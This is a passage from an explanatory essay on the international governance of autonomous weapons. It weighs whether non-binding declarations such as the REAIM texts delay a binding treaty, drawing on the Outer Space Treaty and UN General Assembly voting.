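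States can agree to a treaty even when verification is weak. The parties to the Outer Space Treaty can track satellites from the ground but have no right to inspect them in orbit. They accepted the risk because a state would have gained little by cheating. A state might gain a good deal by cheating on limits on targeting software, so states would probably want better evidence of compliance before agreeing to them.

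### Whether non-binding texts delay binding ones

Campaigners for a treaty, including Stop Killer Robots, make the more basic objection that non-binding texts displace binding law. A government under pressure to act can endorse a list of principles and say it has acted. Its diplomats spend their limited time on summits, and the weaker standard starts to look normal. The American proposal in November 2026 for a non-binding document on autonomous weapons lends this objection some support, because it was an alternative to the protocol that most states in the room preferred.

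Supporters of the non-binding texts reply that they help governments prepare for a treaty, because officials who have never written a policy on AI learn how to do it and governments agree on terms they can use later. Austria, for example, has worked on the Declaration while campaigning for a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty shows that non-binding principles can lead to a binding agreement.

Voting at the UN gives the charge little support. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Nearly three years later, after several non-binding texts, 163 voted in committee for a stronger resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolutions and the stages of voting differ, but there is no sign that endorsing principles made governments less willing to support rules. The United States and Russia resisted a binding protocol in Geneva,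 but Russia had never endorsed the principles.

The charge also depends on whether the REAIM texts have a prospective treaty to displace. Nobody is negotiating one on decision-support systems. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons is still a real option, though, and a non-binding guide adopted when the CCW's experts report in 2028 could let hesitant governments declare the matter closed.

Sponsors could reduce this risk by stating in each text that it does not replace negotiations on binding rules, and by setting a date to review whether states have followed it. Governments that describe the summit texts as a first step could also name the practices they would accept as law. For example, a promise to make training before use compulsory by 2028 would be modest, but outsiders could check whether a government had kept it.
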